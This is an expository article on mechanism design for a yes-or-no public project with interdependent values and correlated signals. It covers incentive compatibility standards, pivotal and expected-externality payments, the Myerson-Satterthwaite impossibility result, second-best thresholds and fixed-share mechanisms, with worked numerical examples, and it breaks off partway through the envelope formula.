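# Public good provision with interdependent values and correlated types: mechanisms for a yes-or-no project

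## The decision, the money and what each person knows

A public good is something that every member of a group can use once it exists, such as a road, a bridge or a flood wall. Public good provision is the problem of deciding whether to build one and how to share its cost when information about its worth is spread among the members. Because people benefit whether or not they have paid, each has a reason to understate what the project is worth to them and let others pay (free riding). Economists treat the problem as part of mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies which rules for collecting reports, making decisions and charging people lead to good outcomes when participants act in their own interest.

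According to Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, almost all existing studies assume that each person knows what the project is worth to them and that one person's valuation gives no information about anyone else's. They point out that neither assumption seems likely to hold for public goods in practice, and their model of a single yes-or-no project drops both.

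### The project and the rule

There are n people, called agents, and one project that costs c. Agent i privately knows one number, the signal s_i, which may stand for a taste, a measurement or a piece of expertise. The signal is often called a "type" in the literature. The list of all signals is s = (s_1, …, s_n), and s_−i is the same list without agent i's entry. The value function v_i(s) gives the amount of money the project is worth to agent i when the signals are s. Everything but the signals is public knowledge, including the value functions.

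A designer, perhaps a town council, announces a mechanism and commits to it. The mechanism has two parts, both based on the signals that agents report: a rule α, which gives the probability of building, and payments t_i, which give the amount agent i hands over (a negative amount is a subsidy). If the true signals are s and the reports are r, agent i's payoff is

U_i(r; s) = α(r)·v_i(s) − t_i(r).

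The reports r determine the decision and the payments, but the project's value depends on the true signals s. A resident who values a flood wall at 70 and pays 50 towards it has a payoff of 20 if it is built. If the wall has an even chance of being built and the resident pays 30 regardless, the expected payoff is 35 − 30 = 5. Economists call these payoffs quasilinear because each unit of money paid lowers the payoff by one unit. Agents are therefore risk-neutral, and a unit of money counts the same for everybody.

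The designer wants the largest possible expected surplus,

E[α(s)·(v_1(s) + … + v_n(s) − c)].

Payments do not appear in the total surplus, because they only move money from one party to another. They matter only through the decision rules they make possible. A designer who could see every signal would build exactly when the sum of the values is at least the cost c. This decision rule is called the first best, and the theory measures every other rule against it.

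Yang and Yang also make three regularity assumptions: each signal lies in an interval, a higher signal raises the agent's own value, and every combination of signals can occur. The last assumption means that no agent can infer another's signal with certainty from their own.

### Signals, values and beliefs

Agents have private values when v_i depends only on agent i's own signal, as in v_1 = 2·s_1, and interdependent values when v_i depends on other agents' signals, as in v_1 = s_1 + s_2/2. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the degree of dependence varies by project. A town with two residents is considering a train station, a library and a bridge. Resident 1 values the station at 2·s_1, the library at s_1/2 + s_2, and the bridge at 3·s_2. Resident 1 therefore knows the station's value exactly and the library's only in part, while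 the bridge's value depends entirely on resident 2's signal.

Milgrom and Weber introduced the general model in 1982 for auctions, and most of the work on it still concerns auctions. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows why it arose there. Two firms want the right to drill a tract of land, and oil sells at 4 a unit. Firm 1 can extract a unit for 1 and firm 2 for 2, but only firm 1 has tested the ground, and it estimates that the tract holds s_1 units. The tract is then worth 3·s_1 to firm 1 and 2·s_1 to firm 2, so firm 2's value depends entirely on an estimate that only firm 1 knows.

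Correlation between signals is separate from interdependence of values. Signals are correlated when learning one agent's signal changes the probabilities of the others' signals, and independent otherwise. Suppose each of two neighbours gets a "high" or a "low" signal, each with probability 0.5. If the signals are independent, a neighbour with a high signal still puts the probability that the other's is high at 0.5. If instead both are high with probability 0.4, both are low with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1, that neighbour puts it at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

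Interdependence affects what the project is worth, and correlation affects what agents believe about one another. Either can hold without the other.

| | Independent signals | Correlated signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Private values** | A bridge whose users know their own tastes, and whose habits have nothing to do with each other | The same bridge in a town where most users work at one shipyard: a worker who would cross daily expects that others would too |
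| **Interdependent values** | A flood wall where one resident has surveyed the river bank and another has inspected the drains: two unrelated facts, each bearing on the risk to all | A flood wall where each resident has kept a rough record of past water levels: several readings of one and the same risk |

In the shipyard town, a worker who learns that a colleague badly wants the bridge will change their forecast of the vote, but the bridge would still save that worker the same number of minutes. In the example of the river bank and the drains, the surveyor's finding gives no hint of the state of the drains, but the drain inspector would pay more for the wall after hearing it. The bottom right-hand cell, where both properties hold, is probably the most common form of interdependence in practice, since people whose evidence has a common source tend to hold similar evidence. The two properties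 are still worth separating, as researchers do. Eden and colleagues note that some papers on interdependent values have assumed correlated signals and others independent ones.

### A running example

Two agents have signals between 0 and 1. The project is worth

v_1 = s_1 + w·s_2 to agent 1, and v_2 = s_2 + w·s_1 to agent 2,

where w ≥ 0 measures how much the other agent's signal matters, and w = 0 is the case of private values. The cost is c = 1 + w. The two values add up to (1 + w)·(s_1 + s_2), so the first best is to build when s_1 + s_2 ≥ 1.

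If the signals are (0.8, 0.6) and w = 0, the values are 0.8 and 0.6. They add up to 1.4 against a cost of 1, so the project should go ahead, with a surplus of 0.4. With w = 0.5, the values are 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. They add up to 2.1 against a cost of 1.5, so the project should still go ahead, with a surplus of 0.6. At (0.3, 0.6) it should not go ahead in either case. Because the cost rises in step with w, the efficient decision is the same for every w, but w affects how hard it is to reach that decision.

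One difference is that, when w = 0.5, an agent whose signal is 0.8 knows only that the project is worth between 0.8 and 1.3 to them before anyone reports.

The example leaves the probabilities of the signals open, so we can pair either value of w with independent or correlated signals, which gives all four cells of the table. Yang and Yang use the same value functions with w = 0.1 and positively correlated signals between 0 and 4.

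### When is the truth the best report?

A mechanism is incentive compatible if agents do best by reporting their signals truthfully. The term has several meanings, which differ in what an agent must be able to assume for truthful reporting to be best.

Interim incentive compatibility, also called Bayesian, requires truth to be best on average, given the agent's own signal and truthful reports by the others:

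E[U_i(s; s) | s_i] ≥ E[U_i((r_i, s_−i); s) | s_i] for every signal s_i and every false report r_i.

The average weights each possible combination of the others' signals by the probability that agent i assigns to it after seeing s_i. Correlation matters directly under this standard, because agents with different signals use different probabilities in the average.

Ex post incentive compatibility removes the averaging. Truth must be best for every profile of the others' signals, provided the others are truthful:

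U_i(s; s) ≥ U_i((r_i, s_−i); s) for every s and every r_i.

An agent who learned all the other signals after reporting would not regret their report. The condition contains no probabilities, so neither the agent nor the designer needs to know any to check it.

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility also removes the proviso about the others' honesty. A strategy is dominant, as Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, defines it, if no other strategy does better against anything the opponents might do. Here that means

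U_i((s_i, r_−i); s) ≥ U_i((r_i, r_−i); s) for every s, every r_i and every r_−i,

where r_−i are the others' reports, true or false. A mechanism that meets this condition also meets the ex post one, and a mechanism that meets the ex post condition also meets the interim one.

*Robust mechanism design* (2005) states that the two stronger standards coincide when values are private. If v_i depends on s_i alone, agent i's payoff depends on the others' reports but not on their true signals. A report of 0.6 therefore affects agent i's payoff in the same way whether or not it is honest.

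The equivalence fails when values are interdependent, because one agent's lie changes what the project appears to be worth to another. In the running example with w = 0.5, if agent 1's signal is 0.3 and agent 2's is 0.1, the project should not go ahead. But if agent 2 reports 0.9 and agent 1 reports truthfully, the reports add up to 1.2 and the designer builds, believing that the project is worth 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 to agent 1. It is actually worth 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Any charge between 0.35 and 0.75 looks acceptable based on the reports but leaves agent 1 with a loss. Agent 1 could have stopped the project by reporting 0 instead. Eden and colleagues describe the same danger in auctions, where one bidder's false report can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another.

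No choice of payments repairs this in the running example. Suppose agent 2 reports 0.6, so that the first-best rule builds when agent 1 reports 0.4 or more. Let p be the amount by which agent 1's payment is higher if the project goes ahead than if it does not. (This has to be a single amount, because if two reports led to the same decision with different payments, agent 1 would always send the one with the lower payment.) With a signal of 0.4, agent 1 must be willing to let the project proceed even if agent 2's true signal is 0. The project is then worth only 0.4 to agent 1, so p can be at most 0.4. With a signal of 0.39, agent 1 must be willing to stop the project even if agent 2's true signal is 1. The project is then worth 0.89 to agent 1, so p must be at least 0.89, which is incompatible with the first condition. The same conflict arises for every w above zero, because signals on either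 side of the threshold can differ by less than w.

Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, show when truth can be a dominant strategy in an auction with the same value functions. They let signals take the evenly spaced values 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. If w·K is greater than 1, truth can be dominant only if an agent's own report has no effect on that agent's chance of winning. If w·K is at most 1, truth can be dominant under any rule that never lowers an agent's chance as their reported signal rises. For example, with w = 0.5 and the signals 0, 0.5 and 1, the possible values run from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. These ranges touch without overlapping, so a price can separate them. Adding the signals 0.25 and 0.75 makes neighbouring ranges overlap. The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no project if "the agent wins" is replaced by "the project goes ahead". Dominant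 strategies are therefore possible with interdependent values, but they require coarse signals and mild interdependence. For signals that vary continuously, the negative conclusion goes back to Williams and Radner's *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*.

*Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) gives an example in which a group chooses how much of a public good to produce, and each unit is worth to an agent their own signal plus γ times the sum of the others' signals. With payments that make truth-telling ex post incentive compatible, an agent's best response to other people's lies is to lie in the opposite direction, by γ times their combined exaggeration. If γ is 0.5 and the others overstate by 0.4 in total, the agent should understate by 0.2. Truth-telling is therefore dominant only when γ is zero, although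 it is ex post incentive compatible in this example for every γ from zero upwards.

That is the main reason work on interdependent values usually takes the ex post condition as its strong standard. This condition still requires agents to expect honesty from the others, and the interim standard also requires them to hold the right probabilities. Under a dominant-strategy mechanism, by contrast, an inexperienced participant need not think about the others at all, which is why Feng and Wu find dominant strategies attractive for large elections or school admissions.

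All these definitions assume that the designer asks agents for their signals. The revelation principle justifies this assumption. If agents reach an outcome in an equilibrium of another procedure, such as a ballot or a round of pledges, they can also reach it in an equilibrium where they report their signals truthfully. The designer uses the reported signals to carry out each agent's strategy from the original procedure. Bergemann and Morris warn that the resulting mechanism may also have equilibria in which agents lie and the outcome is bad.

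### Taking part and covering the cost

Truthful reporting is of little use if people refuse to join. Interim participation requires that no agent expects to lose by taking part, given their own signal:

E[U_i(s; s) | s_i] ≥ 0 for every s_i.

Ex post participation requires that no agent ever loses once all signals are known:

U_i(s; s) ≥ 0 for every s.

Suppose an arrangement leaves a resident 3 better off if the neighbour's signal is high and 1 worse off if it is low, and the two are equally likely. This arrangement meets the interim condition but violates the ex post one. Even the ex post condition protects agents only when everybody reports truthfully. Eden and colleagues observe that with interdependent values no guarantee could cover the case where somebody else has lied, as the figures 0.35 and 0.75 illustrated. The zero on the right-hand side is an agent's payoff without the project,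 so both conditions in effect assume that each agent could refuse and keep things as they are. This standard is generous for a bridge that a refuser could cross anyway.

The money must also come from somewhere. Expected budget balance requires payments to cover the cost on average:

E[t_1(s) + … + t_n(s)] ≥ E[c·α(s)].

Exact budget balance requires them to equal the cost for every profile of signals:

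t_1(s) + … + t_n(s) = c·α(s) for every s.

Suppose a project costing 10 always goes ahead, and the mechanism collects 14 or 6 with equal probability. Payments then cover the cost on average but never equal it. A council with reserves or a line of credit can absorb the difference, but a group of neighbours with no outside funds cannot. When the mechanism collects 6, nobody can supply the missing 4, and when it collects 14, the group must dispose of the extra 4 without affecting anyone's incentives.

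The constraints conflict because an agent must often keep some gain, called an information rent, for truthful reporting to be worthwhile, and that gain cannot help pay for the project. When the first best is unattainable, the aim is the second best, which is the highest expected surplus attainable under whichever versions of the incentive, participation and budget constraints one imposes. Yang and Yang impose ex post incentive compatibility, ex post participation and expected budget balance, and find that an optimal rule then needs only two thresholds.

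## The benchmark: private values and independent signals

The benchmark sets w = 0 in the running example, so values are private and the cost is 1, and assumes the two signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first best is to build when s_1 + s_2 ≥ 1, which happens half the time. The average surplus is 1/6, counting zero when the project is not built. Even in this simple case, the agents will not willingly pay enough to fund the efficient decision.

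### Charging agents for the difference they make

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how to make truth-telling a dominant strategy when values are private. The designer asks all agents to report their values and builds the project if the reports add up to at least its cost. An agent's pivotal signal is the lowest report at which the project would still go ahead, given the others' reports. Each agent pays their pivotal signal if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise.

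In the running example, agent 1's pivotal signal is 1 − s_2. If agent 2 reports 0.6, agent 1 faces a price of 0.4, which it cannot change. Agent 1 wants the project at that price if its value is 0.8 but not if its value is 0.3, and an honest report gives it the decision it wants in both cases. If a false report changes the decision, agent 1 either pays more than the project is worth to it or loses a project that was worth the price.

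The drawback is that the agents' payments don't cover the project's cost. At (0.8, 0.6), agent 1 pays 0.4 and agent 2 pays 0.2, which leaves 0.4 of the cost uncovered. Whenever the project goes ahead, agent 1 gains s_1 − (1 − s_2) = s_1 + s_2 − 1, which is the entire surplus from the project, and agent 2 gains the same amount. The project produces that surplus only once, so an outsider has to cover a deficit of s_1 + s_2 − 1. Averaged over all signals, the deficit is 1/6, equal to the average first-best surplus.

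Kuzmics and Steg (2016), in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, consider deterministic rules for agents whose private values fill an interval. Truthful reporting is then dominant if and only if a higher report never stops the project and each agent pays their pivotal value when it goes ahead, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, state the corresponding result for efficient choices among many alternatives. The designer can therefore add a fee to agent 1's payment, but the fee may vary only with agent 2's report.

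The Clarke tax uses this freedom. Each agent owes an equal share of 1/2 if the project goes ahead, and an agent whose report changes the decision also pays for the loss this causes the other. At (0.9, 0.3), agent 2 would rather stop the project, since their share exceeds their value by 0.2. Agent 1's report changes the decision, so agent 1 pays 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The designer collects 1.2 against a cost of 1. Receipts never fall short of the cost, and the designer keeps 1/12 on average. The fees therefore remove the deficit, but they violate the participation constraint, since agent 2 pays 0.5 for a project worth 0.3 to them.

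No choice of fees balances the budget exactly, even if nobody can refuse to take part. The two fees would have to add up to s_1 + s_2 − 1 when the project goes ahead and to zero when it does not. They would therefore total 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1 at (1, 1). Since each fee depends on only one signal, the profiles (0, 0) and (1, 1) together involve the same four fees as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs of profiles would therefore need the same total, but the first pair requires 1 and the second requires 0.

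### Paying for the average effect instead

In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that the budget problem disappears if telling the truth only has to be each agent's best choice on average, and Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year. Their expected-externality mechanism pays each agent an amount equal to the *average* effect of the agent's report on the others, instead of the actual effect.

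Each agent again starts with a share of 1/2, paid only if the project goes ahead. If agent 1 reports r, the project goes ahead when s_2 ≥ 1 − r, which has probability r. Agent 2's value then averages 1 − r/2, so agent 2's average gain after paying the share is 1/2 − r/2. Multiplying by the probability r, agent 1's report is worth r(1 − r)/2 to agent 2 on average. Agent 2 pays agent 1 this amount, whatever agent 2's own signal is, and agent 1 pays agent 2 the amount calculated in the same way from agent 2's report. These transfers cancel in the total, so the agents together pay 1 when the project goes ahead and 0 when it does not. At (0.8, 0.6), agent 1 receives 0.08 and agent 2 receives 0.12. Agent 1 therefore pays 0.5 − 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.54 overall, and agent 2 pays 0.46.

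Honesty is best on average because agent 1, with signal s_1 and report r, expects

r(s_1 − 1/2) + r(1 − r)/2 = r·s_1 − r²/2,

less a payment to agent 2 that agent 1's report cannot affect. This expression is largest at r = s_1. Truth is no longer dominant, however. An agent 1 who somehow knew that agent 2's signal was 0.6 would report 0.5 instead of 0.8, since the project would still go ahead and the transfer would rise from 0.08 to 0.125.

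The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet covers any number of agents and many kinds of decision. Its main conditions are private values, payoffs linear in money, and beliefs about the other agents that do not vary with an agent's own signal. The last condition matters because the designer has to compute the average effect of a report without knowing the sender's true signal. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also prove a version for some correlated beliefs.

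The mechanism does not ensure that agents who know their signals will participate willingly. The average transfer is 1/12, so an agent with signal s_i expects s_i²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for any signal below about 0.41 and falls to −1/12 at signal 0. Before learning their signals, both agents expect to gain 1/12 and would agree to take part. Brooks and Du (2023) write in *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods* that the mechanism works as long as participation constraints are ex ante. A club could use a founding charter to bind its members before they learn their signals, but a council approaching residents who already know theirs would need the power to compel them.

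### Why the efficient decision cannot pay for itself

If agents may refuse to take part, the deficit of 1/6 does not shrink when honest reporting has to be optimal only on average over the other agent's signal, rather than a dominant strategy. An agent with signal 0.5 could report 0.49 and make the same payments as an agent whose signal is 0.49, while enjoying a project worth 0.01 more whenever it goes ahead. To keep reports honest, the mechanism must let an agent's expected gain rise with the signal at a rate equal to the probability that the project goes ahead. Under the first best, that probability is s_i. An agent with signal 0 must not expect a loss, so an agent with signal s_i must expect a gain of at least s_i²/2. The average of s_i²/2 is 1/6, so the two agents together must gain at least 1/3 on average, but the project yields an average surplus of only 1/6.

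The general result comes from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). A seller owns an object, a buyer may want it, and each knows only their own valuation. A shared project for two people is the same problem if we treat agent 1 as a buyer with value v_1 and agent 2 as a seller with cost c − v_2, the amount by which the project's cost exceeds agent 2's benefit. If agent 1 contributes x, agent 2 pays the remaining c − x and gains v_2 − (c − x) = x − (c − v_2), which is what a seller with that cost gains at price x. Trade is efficient when v_1 ≥ c − v_2, which is the same as the condition for the project to be worth its cost, v_1 + v_2 ≥ c.

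Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism can be efficient, interim incentive compatible and acceptable to both sides at the interim stage without outside money. They assume risk-neutral traders and independent private valuations with positive density on overlapping intervals. For a project, overlap means that the agents' lowest possible values add up to less than the cost and their highest possible values to more, so the efficient decision depends on the signals. They also calculate the smallest subsidy that would make efficiency possible, which is 1/6 for uniform valuations, as in the running example. Paying each agent 1/12 to join the expected-externality mechanism would use exactly this amount.

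The result depends on the density condition. Translated to this setting, their counterexample is a project that costs 4 and two agents who each value it at 0 or 3 with equal probability. Building is efficient only if both values are 3. The rule "build if both agree to pay 2" achieves this, covers the cost exactly and leaves nobody worse off. It works because no agent has a value near 2, and it would fail if values had even a small positive density over the whole interval from 0 to 3.

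The negative result depends on two other assumptions. The first is that payoffs are linear in money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds that two parties can trade efficiently if risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough. The second, standard in the theory, is that one agent's veto stops the project for good. Grüner's *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* instead assumes that a refusal leads to majority voting with equal cost shares, and shows that efficient voluntary mechanisms may then exist.

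The running example supports Grüner's conclusion. Suppose that if either agent refuses the expected-externality mechanism, the two vote on whether to build, with each paying 1/2 if they do, and a coin toss settles ties. An agent with signal 0 always votes no. The other agent votes yes half the time, and the coin toss then favours building half the time, so the agent with signal 0 expects to lose 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. Under the mechanism, this agent expects to lose only 1/12. Agents with any other signal also do better under the mechanism, by at least 1/96. Whether efficient provision can be voluntary therefore depends heavily on what happens when someone refuses. It is natural to assume that each person has a veto when neighbours make a private arrangement, but much less so when a town can tax its citizens.

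### The best rule that covers its cost

If agents have a veto and no subsidy is available, the designer must give up some worthwhile projects. Güth and Hellwig (1986), in *The Private Supply of a Public Good*, identified the second best here while studying how a profit-seeking producer would supply a public good. They assumed independent private values and interim participation, and required that payments cover the cost on average.

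Their solution rests on virtual values. Suppose the designer lets the project go ahead slightly more often for an agent with signal x. The designer can charge for the added benefit, but agents with higher signals could now gain more by reporting x, so their information rents have to rise too. The virtual value subtracts this loss of revenue from the agent's value:

ψ_i(x) = x − (1 − F_i(x))/f_i(x),

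where F_i(x) is the probability of a signal no higher than x and f_i(x) is the density there. For uniform signals ψ_i(x) = x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. A resident who values the project at 0.8 thus adds only 0.6 to what the designer can collect, and one who values it at 0.3 reduces the total by 0.4.

A decision rule can cover its cost on average if the virtual values, added up over the cases where the project goes ahead, are at least as large as the cost:

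E[α(s)·(ψ_1(s_1) + … + ψ_n(s_n) − c)] ≥ 0.

Each agent's chance of getting the project must also never fall as their signal rises. In the running example the bracket is 2(s_1 + s_2) − 3, so s_1 + s_2 must average at least 3/2 over the cases where the project goes ahead. Under the first best it averages only 4/3. The designer can raise the average with the least loss of surplus by dropping the projects with the smallest surplus. If the designer builds only when s_1 + s_2 ≥ k, the average is k + (2 − k)/3, which reaches 3/2 at k = 5/4.

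The second-best rule is therefore to build when s_1 + s_2 ≥ 5/4. The project goes ahead with probability 9/32 instead of 1/2, but the surplus falls only from 1/6 to 9/64, about 16 per cent, because the abandoned projects are the least valuable ones. A profit-maximising producer would build only when the virtual values themselves cover the cost, at s_1 + s_2 ≥ 3/2, which halves the first-best surplus to 1/12.

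For other distributions, the second best builds when

(s_1 + λψ_1(s_1)) + … + (s_n + λψ_n(s_n)) ≥ (1 + λ)c.

The number λ is the extra surplus that one more unit of money in the budget would allow. The designer chooses it so that the budget balances on average, and in the running example it is 1/2. This form requires that each virtual value rise with the signal and that there be some uncertainty about whether the project is worth its cost. The designer also has to know the distributions, since both the virtual values and λ depend on them. Spreading the bill over more people does not solve the problem either. In *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) recall from earlier work that in large groups, voluntary participation generally means the project never goes ahead.

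### Two ways of collecting the money

The designer can implement the 5/4 rule with pivotal payments, which charge 5/4 − s_2 to agent 1 and 5/4 − s_1 to agent 2. Truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy and neither agent ever loses by taking part, but the payments add up to the cost only on average.

The agents can also reach the same decisions by pledging. Myerson and Satterthwaite report a bargaining game, due to Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the version for a shared project, both agents pledge money, build if the pledges add up to at least 1, and split any excess equally. In one equilibrium, an agent with signal s_i pledges 2s_i/3 + 1/12, so the agents build exactly when s_1 + s_2 ≥ 5/4. Agent 1 then pays 1/2 + (s_1 − s_2)/3 and agent 2 pays the rest.

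| Signals | Pivotal payments | Total | Payments after pledging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.65 and 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 |
| (1.0, 0.9) | 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 1 |

Pledging balances the budget in every case and again leaves nobody worse off once the signals are known. But how much an agent should pledge depends on what the other is likely to pledge, so agents must have the right beliefs. In this example, requiring either exact budget balance or dominant strategies alone causes no loss, but requiring both does.

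### Fixed shares and nothing else

Kuzmics and Steg show how restrictive it is to require that truthful reporting be a dominant strategy, that no agent ever lose, and that payments always equal the cost. The best such mechanism, which they call a threshold mechanism, fixes each agent's share of the cost in advance. The project goes ahead if and only if every agent's value is at least their share, and each agent then pays that share.

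We first assume that an agent with the lowest possible value always gains exactly zero. Each agent then pays their pivotal value, which can only fall or stay the same as the others' values rise. So no agent pays more when everyone has the highest possible value than at any other profile where the project goes ahead. Payments add up to c at both profiles, so no agent pays less either. Each agent's payment is therefore the same whenever the project goes ahead.

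With two agents, the payments are fixed even without the assumption about the lowest value. With three or more, dropping that assumption allows mechanisms whose payments vary with the agents' values. Suppose that three agents have values between 1 and 3, that the project costs 5, and that it goes ahead when v_1 + v_2 is at least 5. Agent 1 pays 5 − v_2, agent 2 pays 5 − v_1, and agent 3 pays v_1 + v_2 − 5. Agent 3 has no influence on the decision but never loses, because it pays at most 1 and its value is at least 1. If v_1 is 2.8 and v_2 is 2.6, the payments are 2.4, 2.2 and 0.4.

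Such a mechanism is wasteful, because fixed shares of 2, 2 and 1 permit every project that it permits and also those where the first two agents each value the project at 2.2, which it rejects even though the three values add up to at least 5.4. Kuzmics and Steg prove that for any belief about private values, correlated or not, some threshold mechanism yields at least as much expected surplus as any deterministic mechanism that has dominant strategies, satisfies ex post participation and never runs a deficit. They also show that such a deterministic mechanism must be a threshold mechanism if its budget balances exactly and there is at least one profile at which the project goes ahead but each agent could have stopped it by reporting their lowest value.

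In the running example, fixed shares of p and 1 − p yield an expected surplus of p(1 − p)/2. Equal shares maximize this at 1/8, compared with 9/64 for the second best and 1/6 for the first best. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, bounds the loss from a fixed price for a buyer and a seller with independent valuations. Applied to a project, the result implies that a suitable pair of fixed shares loses at most half of the first-best surplus if the two median values add up to more than the cost.

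Randomising does not help either, under fairly mild conditions. *Optimal Robust Divisible Mechanisms for Public Goods*, by Andreyanov, Copic and Jeong, allows a public good at any scale between 0 and 1, with values and costs proportional to scale. This is mathematically the same as choosing a probability of building. The paper keeps dominant strategies, ex post participation and exact balance. It also assumes that the mechanism reaches full scale for some values, that the scale satisfies a technical continuity condition, and that, whatever the others' values, each agent has some value at which they gain exactly zero. This last assumption holds if the lowest value is zero and agents cannot be subsidised. Every mechanism that meets these conditions is a lottery over fixed shares that add up to the cost.

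For example, the designer might draw agent 1's share at random between 0 and 1 and give agent 2 the rest. At (0.8, 0.6) both agents accept if agent 1's share lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the project goes ahead with probability 0.4. A lottery's surplus is the average of the surpluses from the shares it may draw, so it cannot exceed the surplus from the best of those shares. This lottery yields 1/12, against 1/8 for equal shares. The same argument works for any belief, so for each belief some fixed set of shares is optimal in this class.

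Andreyanov and colleagues construct a case in which even the best fixed shares lose half of the surplus. It can be reproduced with a cost of 12 and values of at most 10. One agent values the project at just under 6 and the other at almost 10, and each is equally likely to be the one with the higher value. The project is always worth about 4 more than it costs. For both agents to accept in both situations, each share would have to be below 6, but the shares must add up to 12, so any fixed shares block the project in at least one situation. The signals are almost perfectly correlated, so a designer who could use the agents' beliefs could check each report against the other and lose almost none of the surplus.

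## Truthful reporting when one person's information matters to others

In the benchmark, pivotal payments work because agents' reports cannot change their own price. When values are interdependent, an agent's report also changes the designer's estimate of what the project is worth to everybody else, which may change that agent's price. A modified charge restores truthful reporting under the ex post standard, as long as a higher signal never makes the project less likely to go ahead.

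### Why the ordinary charge invites exaggeration

With private values, agent 1's pivotal signal equals the cost minus agent 2's value, so the designer can use either as the price. In the running example with w above zero, the two amounts differ. Suppose the designer charges agent 1 the part of the cost that agent 2's value does not cover, based on the reports r_1 and r_2:

c − v_2(r) = 1 + w − r_2 − w·r_1.

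Agent 1's price now falls as agent 1's own report rises. At signals (0.8, 0.6) with w = 0.5, agent 1 pays 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5 when reporting truthfully. Reporting 1 instead raises the project's apparent value to agent 2, so agent 1 pays only 0.4. Misreporting can also change the decision. If agent 1's signal is 0.3, the project should not go ahead, but by reporting 1, agent 1 can get it approved and pay 0.4 for a project worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to agent 1.

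Agent 1 can still gain by misreporting when payoffs are averaged over agent 2's signal. If the signals are independent and uniform, w = 0.5, and agent 2 reports truthfully, then agent 1 does best by reporting twice the true signal or 1, whichever is smaller. With a signal of 0.8, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.55 from reporting 1 and 0.48 from reporting the truth.

McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, study the general version of this charge, in which agents pay for the loss they cause the others, calculated from all the reports. They note that truthful reporting may not be optimal even on average, but they also bound the gain from lying. If no agent's value exceeds M, the gain is at most 2M(n − 1) times the total change that the lie causes in the probabilities of the underlying facts, such as the height of the next flood. Ordinary payments therefore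 leave little to gain from lying when each person knows little that the others' reports do not reveal.

### Charging the value at the pivotal signal

To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the designer can set agent i's price at what the project would be worth to agent i if their signal were only just high enough for the project to go ahead. If it does go ahead, agent i pays v_i(s_i*, s_−i), where s_i* is this pivotal signal.

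In the running example, agent 1's pivotal signal is 1 − s_2, so its price is (1 − s_2) + w·s_2. At (0.8, 0.6) with w = 0.5, agent 1 pays 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and agent 2 pays 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Agent 1's price is still the part of the cost that agent 2's value does not cover, but the designer now calculates agent 2's value as if agent 1's signal were 0.4, which gives a price of 1.5 − (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.7.

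If the project goes ahead and agent 2 is honest, agent 1 gains

(s_1 + w·s_2) − (1 − s_2 + w·s_2) = s_1 + s_2 − 1.

The gain is positive exactly when the project is worth more than it costs, so agent 1 wants the efficient decision and gets it by telling the truth. The terms in w cancel only because agent 2 reports its signal truthfully.

Truthful reporting is therefore ex post incentive compatible but not a dominant strategy. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, make the same point about the corresponding auctions and add that these auctions have more than one equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris use "generalized VCG" (for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves) for payments that make truthful reporting ex post incentive compatible, while McLean and Postlewaite use the same term for the charge that encourages people to exaggerate.

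### Which decision rules allow truthful reporting

The same approach works for many rules besides the first best. When v_i rises with s_i for every agent, payments can make a decision rule α ex post incentive compatible if and only if α never falls as any one agent's signal rises. Yang and Yang base their analysis of the public project on this fact.

To see why the condition is necessary, hold the others' signals fixed and compare a low signal l with a high signal h. An agent with signal h must not gain by reporting l, and an agent with signal l must not gain by reporting h:

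α(h)·v_i(h) − t_i(h) ≥ α(l)·v_i(h) − t_i(l),

α(l)·v_i(l) − t_i(l) ≥ α(h)·v_i(l) − t_i(h).

When we add the two inequalities, the payments cancel and leave

[α(h) − α(l)]·[v_i(h) − v_i(l)] ≥ 0.

The second bracket is positive, so the first cannot be negative. A higher chance of building is worth more to an agent with the higher signal, so there is no price at which the agent with the lower signal would buy the higher chance and the agent with the higher signal would decline it.

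The same inequalities determine the payments. Let U_i(s) be agent i's payoff when everyone is honest. Rearranging gives

α(l)·[v_i(h) − v_i(l)] ≤ U_i(h) − U_i(l) ≤ α(h)·[v_i(h) − v_i(l)].

As h approaches l, the two bounds meet (at all but a few signals where α jumps), so the payoff must rise at a rate equal to α times the slope of v_i in agent i's own signal. Adding up these increases from the lowest signal, 0, gives the envelope formula:

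U_i(s) = U_i(0, s_−i) + ∫ α(z, s_−i)·v_i′(z, s_−i) dz, with z running from 0 to s_i,

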